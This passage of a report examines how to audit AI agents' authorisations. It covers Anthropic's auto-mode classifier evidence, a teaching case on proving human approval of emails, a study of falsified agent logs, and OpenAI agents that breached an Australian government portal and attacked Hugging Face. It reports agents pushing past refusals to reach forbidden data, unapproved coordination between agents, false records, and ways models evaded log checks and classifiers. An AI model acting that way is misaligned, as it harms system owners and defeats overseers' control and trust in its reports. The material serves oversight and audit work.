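Anthropic also gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions, leaving out the agent's explanations and the results its tools returned. Anthropic wanted to prevent the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and found that adding this material made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far. As a result, the classifier can't always determine where something came from. If Claude tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier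 can't distinguish an ID Claude found in a list from one it invented.

### The evidence and who supplied it

Besides the experiment with testers, Anthropic offered three kinds of evidence for the new default.

One was an analysis of real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

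These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't directly compare the safety of the two modes. If the system flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions (invented rates), 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions per 100,000 would be harmful, and auto mode would be slightly worse. The true flagging rates may well be similar, but the conclusion depends on them and Anthropic didn't publish them. Users also chose their own mode, and those who stayed with manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

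Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the classifier by spending two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks that the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on the unseen attacks are more trustworthy because Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier against them. Anthropic warns that the 7% miss rate doesn't apply to real traffic.

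Trajectory Labs, the other outside tester, examined prompt injection. It ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review, 5.83% succeeded. This is weaker evidence for changing the default than it appears, because auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. With every safeguard of this kind switched off, the attacks succeeded against the Claude models only 0.09% of the time, which is about two successes in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720. The test is therefore evidence of Claude's own resistance to injection, and only marginally of the classifier's effectiveness.

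Anthropic commissioned the Trajectory Labs test, hired the vendor and summarised all the results in its own article. To its credit, it included details that favour OpenAI, such as OpenAI's release of a newer version of Auto-review the week before.

The data in Anthropic's August article may not fully support the October extension. Anthropic says that the data is specific to Claude Code, and that it used the findings to strengthen auto mode in its other products. But an agent that handles email or documents can do different kinds of damage from one that edits code.

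### Interests, contrary findings and time

Anthropic sells the agent, supplies the classifier and benefits when customers leave Claude running for longer. The August article makes the commercial case openly. It reports that among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, users submit about 25% more code changes, though these customers may have been more productive anyway. A companion piece, *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), describes human oversight of long sessions as a bottleneck. Anthropic did remove one conflict of interest when it stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's extra computing, since it would otherwise have earned money from every check. One contributor to the August article also wrote the March account of building auto mode, so the people who assessed the classifier included someone close to its design.

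The most important contrary finding is in that March account. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude tried to go beyond what an employee had authorised, and the classifier let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. For example, a user might have asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier took this as consent to overwrite the project's history.

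Anthropic concluded then that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who skip all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who approve every action carefully. The August article doesn't repeat the 17% or give an updated figure. It says that "on every measure we tested, auto mode matched or outperformed manual review", and it compares auto mode with typical users. The classifier may have improved a great deal since March, but someone who read only the August article wouldn't know that Anthropic had once measured a higher miss rate on real cases. An authorisation record should contain this kind of conflicting evidence. The article does advise people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which fits the earlier conclusion.

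In all three of the article's examples from inside Anthropic, the classifier stopped the action. One was an attempt to shut down about two thousand running workloads. An account of the actions it failed to stop would have been more useful to an auditor.

The new default came about 20 weeks after the preview and five weeks after general release. Anthropic gave individual subscribers one week's notice. It gave enterprise customers longer so that their administrators could review the change first. Anthropic hasn't published when the people who made the decision received the results or how long they considered them, so these intervals don't measure review time. According to Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, Anthropic's Cat Wu had told a conference audience the month before that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". The company may have had the results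 by then, but outsiders couldn't check the claim until August.

### What an outside auditor would still need

The published account is more detailed than most companies offer for a change to a product setting. It explains why Anthropic acted and on what evidence, but it is an argument for a decision already made. To judge whether the decision was informed, an auditor would also ask for:

- the name or role of whoever approved the change, the date, and the material they had in front of them
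- any objections from staff, and Anthropic's answers to them
- the list of dangerous commands, with each tester's answer and the number of prompts before it
- the number of sessions in each mode, and the share that the safety system flagged
- the August classifier's results on the 52 real cases, and its rate of false alarms
- Apollo's and Trajectory Labs' own reports, and any contract terms on what they could publish
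- harmful actions that the classifier has allowed since August 14, and the level of harm at which Anthropic would reverse the default

The auditor would also want to know which alternatives Anthropic considered. In Anthropic's own data, people who approve nearly every command reject 39% of plans. This suggests an alternative in which Claude Code asks for fewer decisions, at points where the user has something to think about, and leaves routine commands to the classifier. Under the English rule on council officers' decisions, an officer who had considered and rejected such an alternative would have to record it.

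Tests independent of Anthropic would also help. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes one by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich. They built 128 scenarios from four routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches of a project, and varied how specific the user's instruction was, how much the action would affect and how risky it was. These scenarios test the weakness Anthropic found in March, where a vague instruction appears to permit a drastic action.

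### Anthropic's policy on wider autonomy

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from the model, covers autonomy in general terms. Anthropic expects to let AI systems do more on their own as its trust in their values and behaviour grows. The company sees giving them high-stakes power that can't be taken back as a much larger step that calls for extreme caution.

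The new default is consistent with this in one respect, because users and administrators can revoke it at any time. But the constitution makes wider autonomy depend on trust in Claude, whereas most of the August evidence for the change concerns the quality of the classifier and the inattention of human reviewers. People miss 86% of dangerous commands, which is a good reason to replace the prompts with something better but doesn't justify trusting Claude more. The clearest evidence about the model itself is the Trajectory Labs result with the safeguards off, which covers only one kind of attack.

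The constitution also sets no measure of trust and no procedure for deciding that trust has grown enough. An auditor therefore can't check the August decision against it the way they could check user 17's approval against the insurer's delegation schedule.

Revoking the grant may also become harder over time. Anthropic reports that Garner Health has made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, and that Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, leaves research agents running overnight. Nuro could return to manual approval by changing a setting, but it would then need somebody awake to answer the prompts.

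## A document agent's emails: proving that a person approved

Codex and Claude Code run the agent, collect the user's answer and record both in their own logs, so an auditor who relies on those logs has to trust the program being audited. Such a log may be good enough for a programmer's own files, but it is weaker evidence when a firm promises its clients that a person approves everything its agent sends.

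Zhao examines such a promise in a teaching case with invented records. A firm's document agent may read one folder, summarise its contents and email documents, and the firm says that "a person approves every external email". On 6 March 2026, the agent emails an attachment to a press address after someone confirms in its chat window. The mail gateway, a server that every outgoing email must pass through, logs the delivery. But the separate server that issues the agent's permissions has no permission on file for this email.

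### Turning the promise into a testable claim

Nobody can check the firm's sentence as it stands, because it names no period, no version of a policy and no records. Zhao calls a claim auditable once it specifies four things, before anyone reads a record. "Our agent is safe" fails at this stage. The firm's promise can pass if someone rewrites it:

| Element | The rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: before the agent sends an attachment outside the firm, a signed-in person must approve a permission that names the recipient and the exact file |
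| Actions and period | Every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's own log; the permission log, written by the authorization server; the delivery log, written by the mail gateway |
| Decision rule | One of three verdicts, defined below |

The new claim is narrower than the original. It covers only emails with attachments, and under it a person may approve several documents for one recipient in a single step. A client who had heard only the original claim would probably want to know about both differences.

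The decision rule has three possible verdicts:

- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one email in scope broke the policy. If the breach is a missing permission, the log that should hold it must be complete for the relevant period.
- Supported: there is evidence that the records captured every email in scope, and each one followed the policy.
- Undecidable: anything else. The auditor then names the record that is missing.

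Supporting the claim that a person approved every email requires evidence about all of them, because a single unapproved email would contradict it. In *Auditable Agents*, an earlier framework that Zhao co-wrote, each verdict covered a single action, so nobody had to show that the set of actions was complete.

### Hashes, signatures and grants

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters however long the file is. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. A permission that contains a document's hash therefore applies only to that exact version of the document.

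A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one secret and publishes the other, and anyone with the published key can check that the holder of the secret key signed this exact text.

A hash chain protects a whole log. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so if somebody edits entry 5, its new hash no longer matches the copy stored in entry 6. They could then hide the edit by recomputing every later entry. To catch this, another party has to hold a recent hash from the original chain, called a checkpoint, which the recomputed chain won't match.

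OAuth is the standard behind the screens where people let one app use their account on another. The person signs in to an authorization server and agrees to what the app requests. The server issues the permission, called a grant, and gives the app a token to present when it acts. In Zhao's case, the agent is the app, the server signs each token, and the grant names the recipient and the attachment's hash.

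### Five states of the evidence

Zhao gives the auditor different evidence in each of five states, labelled A to E.

In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step and lets the agent email any address, although the agent's task involves only one outside lawyer. The firm may want to restrict which addresses the agent can email. But the configuration contains no emails, so the auditor can't determine whether the claim about March is true.

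In State B, all three records match for one email from 4 March. The authorization server logged at 10:02:11 that a user called Alvarez had approved a grant for this recipient and this hash. The agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged its delivery a second later, with a matching hash that the gateway had computed itself. This email followed the policy, but confirming the claim still requires matching every other March delivery to a grant. The records also don't show how long any review took, because the server logged only the approval.

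The press email of 6 March is in state C. The agent's log contains a confirmation under Alvarez's account but doesn't identify a grant. The gateway confirms the delivery. The server's log is complete for the relevant period and contains no grant covering that delivery, which contradicts the March claim.

That verdict depends heavily on the log being complete. The policy allows a person to approve documents some time before the agent sends them, so the relevant period starts when someone could first have issued a grant still valid on 6 March. If the server had lost an hour of the log from that period, the press email would be undecidable too.

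State D has such a gap. The agent's log entry for another email records no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records. The firm also lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The auditor can't tell whether anyone approved the email, so the verdict is undecidable, and the auditor reports the lost log as a separate failing.

In state E, the signatures and hash chain in the agent's log pass every check. However, the log lists three outside emails with attachments, while the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that it doesn't log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The fourth email remains undecidable until another record identifies the sender.

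None of the five states supports the whole claim. To confirm it, the auditor would need a complete gateway log for March and a valid grant for every delivery in that log.

### Why a click is not a grant

Alvarez, or someone using that account, apparently clicked yes to confirm the press email. The verdict still goes against the firm because the only record of the click comes from the agent's own interface. A fault in that interface, or an attacker who controls it, could produce the same entry without any click. In state B, a server that the agent can't alter issues the grant after the user signs in there.

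A grant also records what the user approved. If the agent swaps the attachment after the approval, the new file's hash won't match the grant. The gateway could check for the grant before it delivers an email, which would block an unapproved email instead of only exposing it later. A faulty interface could display one document and send another, much as Anthropic's seeded prompts displayed a command different from the real one, and a log containing only "yes" wouldn't reveal the mismatch.

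The IETF, an internet standards body, has a working-group draft on this subject called AI Identity Management System (AIMS). As Zhao quotes it, confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and a developer has to bind them to a grant from the authorization server.

This may look too formal, since Alvarez may have wanted the email to go out, and Zhao accepts that the verdict doesn't rule that out. The verdict is that the firm broke its own policy. The firm could write a different policy under which a click is enough, but then the only evidence of approval would be a record that the agent's side wrote, and no auditor could find the claim of approval supported.

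Grants also have a weakness, because people can't read hashes. Alvarez has to trust that the program displaying the document computed the hash from the same file. If the agent's interface does both, a separate server adds less than it seems to. The firm would do better to have the server, or another program outside the agent's control, display the document and the recipient, though even that wouldn't show what Alvarez understood.

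### Two histories that leave the same log

State E raises the more general question of whether a better log could have satisfied the auditor without the gateway. Zhao gives a short proof that it couldn't.

Suppose the agent sent two emails in March, both with valid grants, and logged both. If it had also sent a third email without a grant and not logged it, the log would contain the same two entries. The hashes and signatures would also be the same, because the agent computes them from the entries it writes. Numbering the entries wouldn't reveal the third email, because the two logged entries would be numbered 1 and 2 in either case.

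An auditor who has only this log must give the same verdict in both histories. The only safe verdict is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong if the agent sent the third email and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't.

A checkpoint doesn't change this. If the agent deletes an entry after another party has received the hash, the chain exposes the deletion, but it can't reveal that the agent never wrote an entry. Hashes and signatures protect a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the recorded entries, but showing that the log is complete, with no event missing, requires evidence from elsewhere. Zhao's proof even makes an assumption in the agent's favor, that it may leave actions out but never invents any.

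The gateway resolves the disagreement by logging the third email. An auditor can then compare the gateway's log with the agent's. A delivery missing from the agent's log is an omission, while an entry with no matching delivery is an email the agent claims to have sent but didn't. If the grant log is complete and has no entry for the third email, it contradicts the claim that a person approved that email.

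The same argument applies to the gateway. If the agent could reach a webmail service, it could send an email that never appeared in the gateway's log. The auditor therefore needs separate evidence that the firm's network forces every external email through the gateway. The auditor could also ask recipients what they received, as financial auditors ask third parties for confirmations, but this only works for recipients the auditor knows about.

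The invented insurer from earlier can already check its claims agent's log against its bank's records. These show every payment that leaves the account, and the agent can't edit them.

### Sixteen frameworks and a second writer

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness, which is the program that runs an agent and calls tools on the model's behalf. It found none. Thirteen frameworks keep nothing of the kind, and the other three keep a log that only allows additions, but the harness writes it.

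A language model read the source code and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from another vendor also found no such record in any framework and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen individual verdicts. Human annotators didn't check this finding. They re-judged 33 of the audit's other verdicts and agreed with 26, one short of the target the researchers had set in advance. The researchers draw no conclusions from those other properties.

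To test whether a seal helps, the researchers added a hash chain to the coding agent aider's own record, then made aider falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed its check all 28 times. Zhao's argument predicts the result for the omissions. Similarly, the check misses the invented sentences because the chain protects whatever the harness writes, true or not.

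Records can also be wrong without any tampering. SWE-agent, a research tool for fixing software, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves a record that omits both the reply and the rejection. Its records left out tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nothing in those 33 showed that they were faulty. Nearly all of them came from SWE-agent.

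A careful reader doesn't solve the problem either. The researchers altered one item in each of 115 records and asked three models and a group of people whether anyone had changed them:

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Human majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most, but it also raised false alarms on two in five clean records. The models were much better at naming the software fault that an agent had been working on, which they did in 74% to 91% of runs. They also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their citations that had support beyond the agent's own words. An approver who asks a model to verify an agent's log should expect the same overconfidence.

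Dai and colleagues then added a second log, in which a separate process recorded every message between the harness and the model, every program the harness started and every file it changed. Simple rules compared this log with the harness's own record in both directions. For a test of 84 runs with GPT-5.5, the researchers fixed the rules before any records existed. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records, although in 15 of them it reported calls that SWE-agent had in fact dropped. With only 84 clean records, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%.

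In an earlier test, the rules found 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions that the researchers had named beforehand, they also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Adding exceptions after reading the records reduced those false flags to one. The later test, whose rules were fixed in advance, is therefore better evidence.

The researchers also looked for ways around the ledger. A model that knew the rules failed in all 65 attempts to get newly written text accepted, but succeeded in all 35 attempts when it copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. After a one-line fix, all 50 further attempts failed. In another experiment, the harness told the model that a failing test had passed and recorded the same false result. The log of messages also contained the false result, but the log of programs had the failing test's exit code, which exposed the false result in all 11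 cases.

The study has an important gap for authority requests because the three consumer products in it ran with every confirmation answered in advance, so no human approved anything. A log of model messages and running programs would not reliably record who clicked yes. For approvals, the second writer has to be something like Zhao's authorization server.

### What current drafts require

AIMS is the strongest candidate to become a standard. It grew out of *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by employees of companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta. The IETF's document page shows that a working group has since adopted it, but it remains a draft and imposes no legal duty. Zhao reports that AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records with seven minimum fields. API Evangelist, a website about software interfaces, lists several fields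 from what appears to be the earlier version: the agent's identifier, the person it acts for, the resource, the decision and an identifier linking related records. The minimum includes the action but not the details that determine its effect, so a record could meet it without showing whom the agent emailed.

*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026), an individual draft, would close that gap. It ties a signed record to the exact request before the agent sends it, and pairs that record with a second one of what the agent sent.

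*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) offers a fuller log format with twelve mandatory fields, a hash chain and optional signatures. One mandatory field states whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action. Without it, a log written afterwards could pass for proof that someone had checked in advance. For high-risk systems, Sharif wants the authorisation and the result recorded separately whenever an agent changes something outside itself, which would help with failures like the cancelled strikes. The draft allows agents with weak forms of identification to log their own actions and recommends an independent recorder for the rest. It is one person's proposal, and the IETF's page for its first version shows no endorsement. The August revision still gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's logging duties for high-risk systems, but lawmakers have postponed them to December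 2027 at the earliest.

A research preprint has the most precise definition. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, defines the evidence record for an action *a* as

*e(a) = ⟨Π, D(a), C, R, χ, μ⟩*

Here Π is the full chain of people and agents through which the authority passed, D(a) is the decision, and C is the set of policy clauses behind it. R states whether each part of the system carried out the decision, χ links the record to related ones, and μ is the cryptographic seal. An auditor can use Π to check whether each party was entitled to pass on the authority it passed on. Tallam also requires the system to distinguish a missing record from an action that never took place, which matters in state D.

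All three designs omit most of what an auditor needs to judge whether an approval was informed:

| Design | Evidence the approver had | Sources of that evidence | Conflicts | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS | No field in the accounts of it | No field in the accounts of it | No field in the accounts of it | No field in the accounts of it |
| Agent Audit Trail | Optional hash of the material sent to the approver | Only for sanctions checks | Absent | Absent |
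| Tallam's evidence record | Policy clauses, but not what a person saw | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The Agent Audit Trail comes closest. When an agent refers a decision to a person, the entry must give the agent's reason and may include a hash of the context the agent supplied. The format also has a field for a person's reasons, but it applies when the person intervenes or overrides the agent, so someone who simply approves has no obvious place to explain why. Another field records the time from the start of the action to its completion, which doesn't show how long anybody spent reading.

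These omissions are understandable, because the designers mainly wanted to establish who did what under which permission. Zhao mentions work by Ojewale and colleagues that links tamper-evident audit trails to approvals, waivers and attestations, which is closer to a decision record. But a company that adopted any of the three designs and nothing else could show that Alvarez approved the email yet have no record of why.

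### Cost and privacy

A second writer takes work to build and resources to run. In *Hearsay*, the ledger needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked, and the researchers' own version used 2.78 times as much. The code was short, at about 230 lines plus 15 to 26 for each record format. The burden is smallest where the second record already exists, as with a mail gateway or a bank, and largest for actions that stay inside one computer. A sensible firm would begin with actions that send something out, spend money or can't be undone.

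Approvals also take people's time. If every email needed its own grant, Alvarez might soon approve them as quickly as the testers in Anthropic's study approved commands. Zhao replies that one grant can cover a batch of named documents for one recipient, and an auditor can still check each email against it. Alvarez would then make fewer decisions, but would have several documents to read before each one and might read only the first.

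The privacy objection is harder to answer, because a complete ledger of an agent's messages could contain clients' documents and much of what employees typed. Zhao recommends that the second record hold only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on who can read it and for how long. For the firm's claim, those fields are the sender, the recipient, the time and a hash of each attachment, so the gateway never has to store the documents.

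Sharif goes further by forbidding raw inputs and outputs in the log and using hashes instead. Sharif also recommends pseudonyms for human operators. A hash can still expose an email address, because anyone with a list of likely addresses can hash each one and look for a match. Auditors can use a hash to confirm that a document is the one Alvarez received, but not to find out what it said. If the firm has deleted the original, it has also lost the evidence for the approval. The firm therefore has to keep the originals, under tighter access rules than the log, for as long as someone might question the approval.

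People may also have a legal right to have their data erased. Sharif's format replaces a deleted entry with a marker that preserves the entry's hash, its time and the stated reason for deletion, so the rest of the chain remains verifiable. This is a reasonable compromise if someone independent controls the deletions. If the agent or its operating team can delete entries, they could remove the one for the press email and give privacy as the reason.

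## OpenAI's agents on Australian government sites: reconstruction without a request

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent entered the non-public part of an Australian government website. Unlike the document agent, whose press email went out only after someone clicked yes, it asked no one, so there was no request or answer to record. Most of what the public knows about the incident comes from logs that OpenAI searched almost two months later.

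The site was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which Services Australia runs for researchers who want aggregate figures on the country's public health insurance. *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the agent how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, and expected it to answer from published statistics. The portal refused some of the agent's requests, and the agent gained access another way.

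### Eighty-three days to the first notice

In November, the Minister for Government Services, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, gives a timeline based on them. The table adds the Prime Minister's announcement and a count of the days.

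| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12pm | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
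| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security bodies learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

Other accounts date the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States. An auditor matching OpenAI's log against the portal's would need both logs to record the time zone.

OpenAI sent its email to an address where members of the public report security flaws, and Services Australia's staff checked that inbox once a day. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that the Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach weeks earlier. OpenAI's internal record of who was told, and when, should show whether Altman knew.

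*OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted before a parliamentary committee in October that Services Australia might never have found the breach by itself. The public account therefore began with OpenAI, whose agent had broken in.

### What the activity logs could establish

OpenAI could use its logs to tell Services Australia that the model had run commands, read internal files, taken aggregate statistics and written files. It could also identify three other agencies whose sites its models had used, and offer each technical help.

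The logs were less reliable as evidence of what hadn't happened. The September email reported no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI published a fuller statement (summarised in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, 2026) that listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI still found no sign that the model had accessed anyone's medical records. The change may reflect further work on the same logs, but an agency that relied on the email might have seen no reason to replace its passwords.

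The account of the other sites changed too. Marles first described the activity there as "entirely normal" and said it involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A few days later, OpenAI said a model had received technical settings and operational logs at the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. It also said it couldn't tell whether the agents should have been able to get the survey statistics they retrieved at the Victorian health department, because that depended on the department's own access policy. Even a complete log of the agents' actions couldn't resolve this without the department's access rules as they stood in June.

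Anthropic told the committee that it had looked for similar cases on Australian government sites and found none. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the search covered hundreds of millions of conversation records. This is some reassurance, but how much depends on what share of the agents' activity those records captured and how well the search could detect a break-in.

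### The decision nobody made

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) states that the company's models accessed the sites "in ways they were not authorised to", so an auditor does not have to prove this from the logs, which would be difficult. With Zhao's press email, the missing grant proved a breach only because the permission log was complete. An activity log that was never meant to record permissions cannot show that none was granted.

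No one at OpenAI could have repaired the gap by approving access, because the files belonged to Services Australia and only that agency was entitled to grant it. Had the agent stopped and asked an OpenAI engineer, or an automated reviewer like the one in Codex, an approval would have been a record of the approver exceeding their own authority. The portal's blocks already amounted, in effect, to a refusal, and Albanese described them as "telling the AI agent, 'no'".

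People at OpenAI had earlier decided, though, to run an experimental model, without the full safeguards of the public products, on tasks that took it onto live websites. That decision authorized a very large number of future actions, and an auditor would probably learn more from the record of it than from the agent's log. The auditor would want to see who approved the arrangement, what they knew about how the model behaved when a site refused it, and whether anyone had proposed using saved copies of websites instead.

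Australian law may soon give companies a reason to keep such a record. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review in November, and officials are now considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. A court trying that offence would have to look at what the company decided before the agent acted. There has been no prosecution over the June breach. The federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

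### Hugging Face: records from both ends

Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, detected and contained the July attack itself, then disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack on 20 July. Its records could show which models were behind the intrusion that Hugging Face had recorded. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, identified GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both running with reduced refusals for a test of hacking ability. OpenAI called these findings preliminary.

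METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, then investigated independently. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine reports that they counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board nobody had approved, and that roughly 700 of those agents went on to join the attack. Hugging Face probably could not have produced these figures from its own systems, because the agents were communicating with each other, so investigators needed records from inside the evaluation.

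A message log is also weak evidence of influence. About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, so access to the messages can't by itself explain why the other 700 joined. Infosecurity Magazine recommends recording which inputs each agent retrieved, when, and whether they affected a decision. The inputs and retrieval times are easy to log, but evidence that an input affected a decision usually comes from the agent's own written reasoning, which may be incomplete, as it was in Anthropic's experiment with hints.

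Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to calling such agents "rogue", because OpenAI had directed them to do the task and given them the access. An auditor can accept her point without excusing the attack. The agents had authority to attack the targets in the test. If that grant of authority had listed the permitted targets, an attempt on Hugging Face would clearly have been outside it, whatever people called the agents.

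### The cost of looking back

OpenAI found the Australian breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". By early October, it was using AI models on around 7,000 dedicated GPUs to go through about 50 petabytes of data. The company put the cost at more than US$500,000 a day. That is about $3 per GPU-hour, which suggests that the figure covers computing and little staff time.

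The review has led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents with its agents. But it relies on language models to read the records, and language models were unreliable checkers of agents' records in the tests by Dai and colleagues, so a negative result deserves less confidence than the review's cost suggests.

Watching agents while they work also costs money. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's own estimate. That percentage can't be compared directly with a daily bill in dollars, but live monitoring, unlike a review in August, can stop an action.

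Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how the new system works. Probes first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, then reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use. Other agents can read the whole transcript and decide whether to involve a person. When OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity through this system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

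That replay is weak evidence, because OpenAI built up its monitoring after it knew what had happened. A new incident in September was a fairer test. A model in training reached the live internet, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking three minutes later. One success isn't enough to estimate a detection rate, but 18 minutes is much better than 54 days.

### Linking each action to a grant

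These monitors look for behaviour that developers didn't intend, which leaves a lot to interpretation. A log could instead list each action with the identifier of the grant that covers it. A program outside the agent's control would check whether a grant in force allowed the operation on that system at that time. If none did, the program would log an entry with the action, note that no grant covered it and that no request had been made, and raise an alert. Someone looking for unauthorised actions later could search for those entries before reading 50 petabytes of transcripts.

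A rule that checked only the web address would have passed everything the Medicare agent did on the portal, because the agent was allowed to visit it and read its published figures. The grant therefore has to say what the agent may do at an address, but nobody can list that in advance for every site on the open web. For cases like the Victorian statistics, the program needs a third result besides "covered" and "not covered", and those cases have to go to a person.

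Recording refusals would make the sorting much easier. Before the agent turned to the Medicare portal, it had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. That attempt was the earliest possible warning, but a log of successful breaches would have omitted it because the agent stole nothing. A useful rule would flag any agent that is refused, doesn't ask for permission and keeps trying to reach the same kind of material.

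The same rule would help the insurer. Suppose user 17 refuses to let the claims agent pay a $12,000 claim, and the agent then makes three payments of $4,000. Each payment is below the agent's $5,000 limit, so each matches a valid grant. A reviewer can see that the agent paid the refused claim anyway only if the log links the refusal to the same claim number.

False alarms limit how broad the rules can be. If a company checks two billion runs and wrongly flags one in 10,000 (invented figures), its staff will get 200,000 false alerts and will soon approve them the way Anthropic's testers approved commands. It would make sense to have staff first review the cases where an agent got through after a refusal, and to leave most of the rest to automated review.

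### Who must be told, and when

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the 29 days between documenting the breach and reporting it to "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon later told the committee that the company had learned to inform people even with partial information. The correction about credentials supports his point, because the first notice was still inaccurate after four weeks of checking. Two notices would work better. A short one would go out straight away with the system, the time and what remains unknown, and a full one would follow, stating what has changed.

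The review recommended mandatory reporting within a fixed time, and the government expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. This seems sensible, because otherwise companies with better logs would be more likely to find incidents that expose them to penalties. The time limit was still unclear in November. Kwon said OpenAI had reported a later case to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

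A 48-hour deadline starting at detection would have moved the Medicare notice from 10 September to about 14 August. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, and the deadline would never start for a company that never searched its logs, so companies need an alerting duty as well as a reporting duty.

The record should also name in advance who will receive the notice. An agent on the open web may end up on any organisation's site, so the developer needs a default contact in each country, such as the national cyber security agency, as well as the site's owner. The developer should log when a person acknowledges the notice, and telephone if nobody does within a few hours. In September, that would have saved the day and a half the notice spent in the inbox, and perhaps much of the week that followed.

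### Turning agents back on

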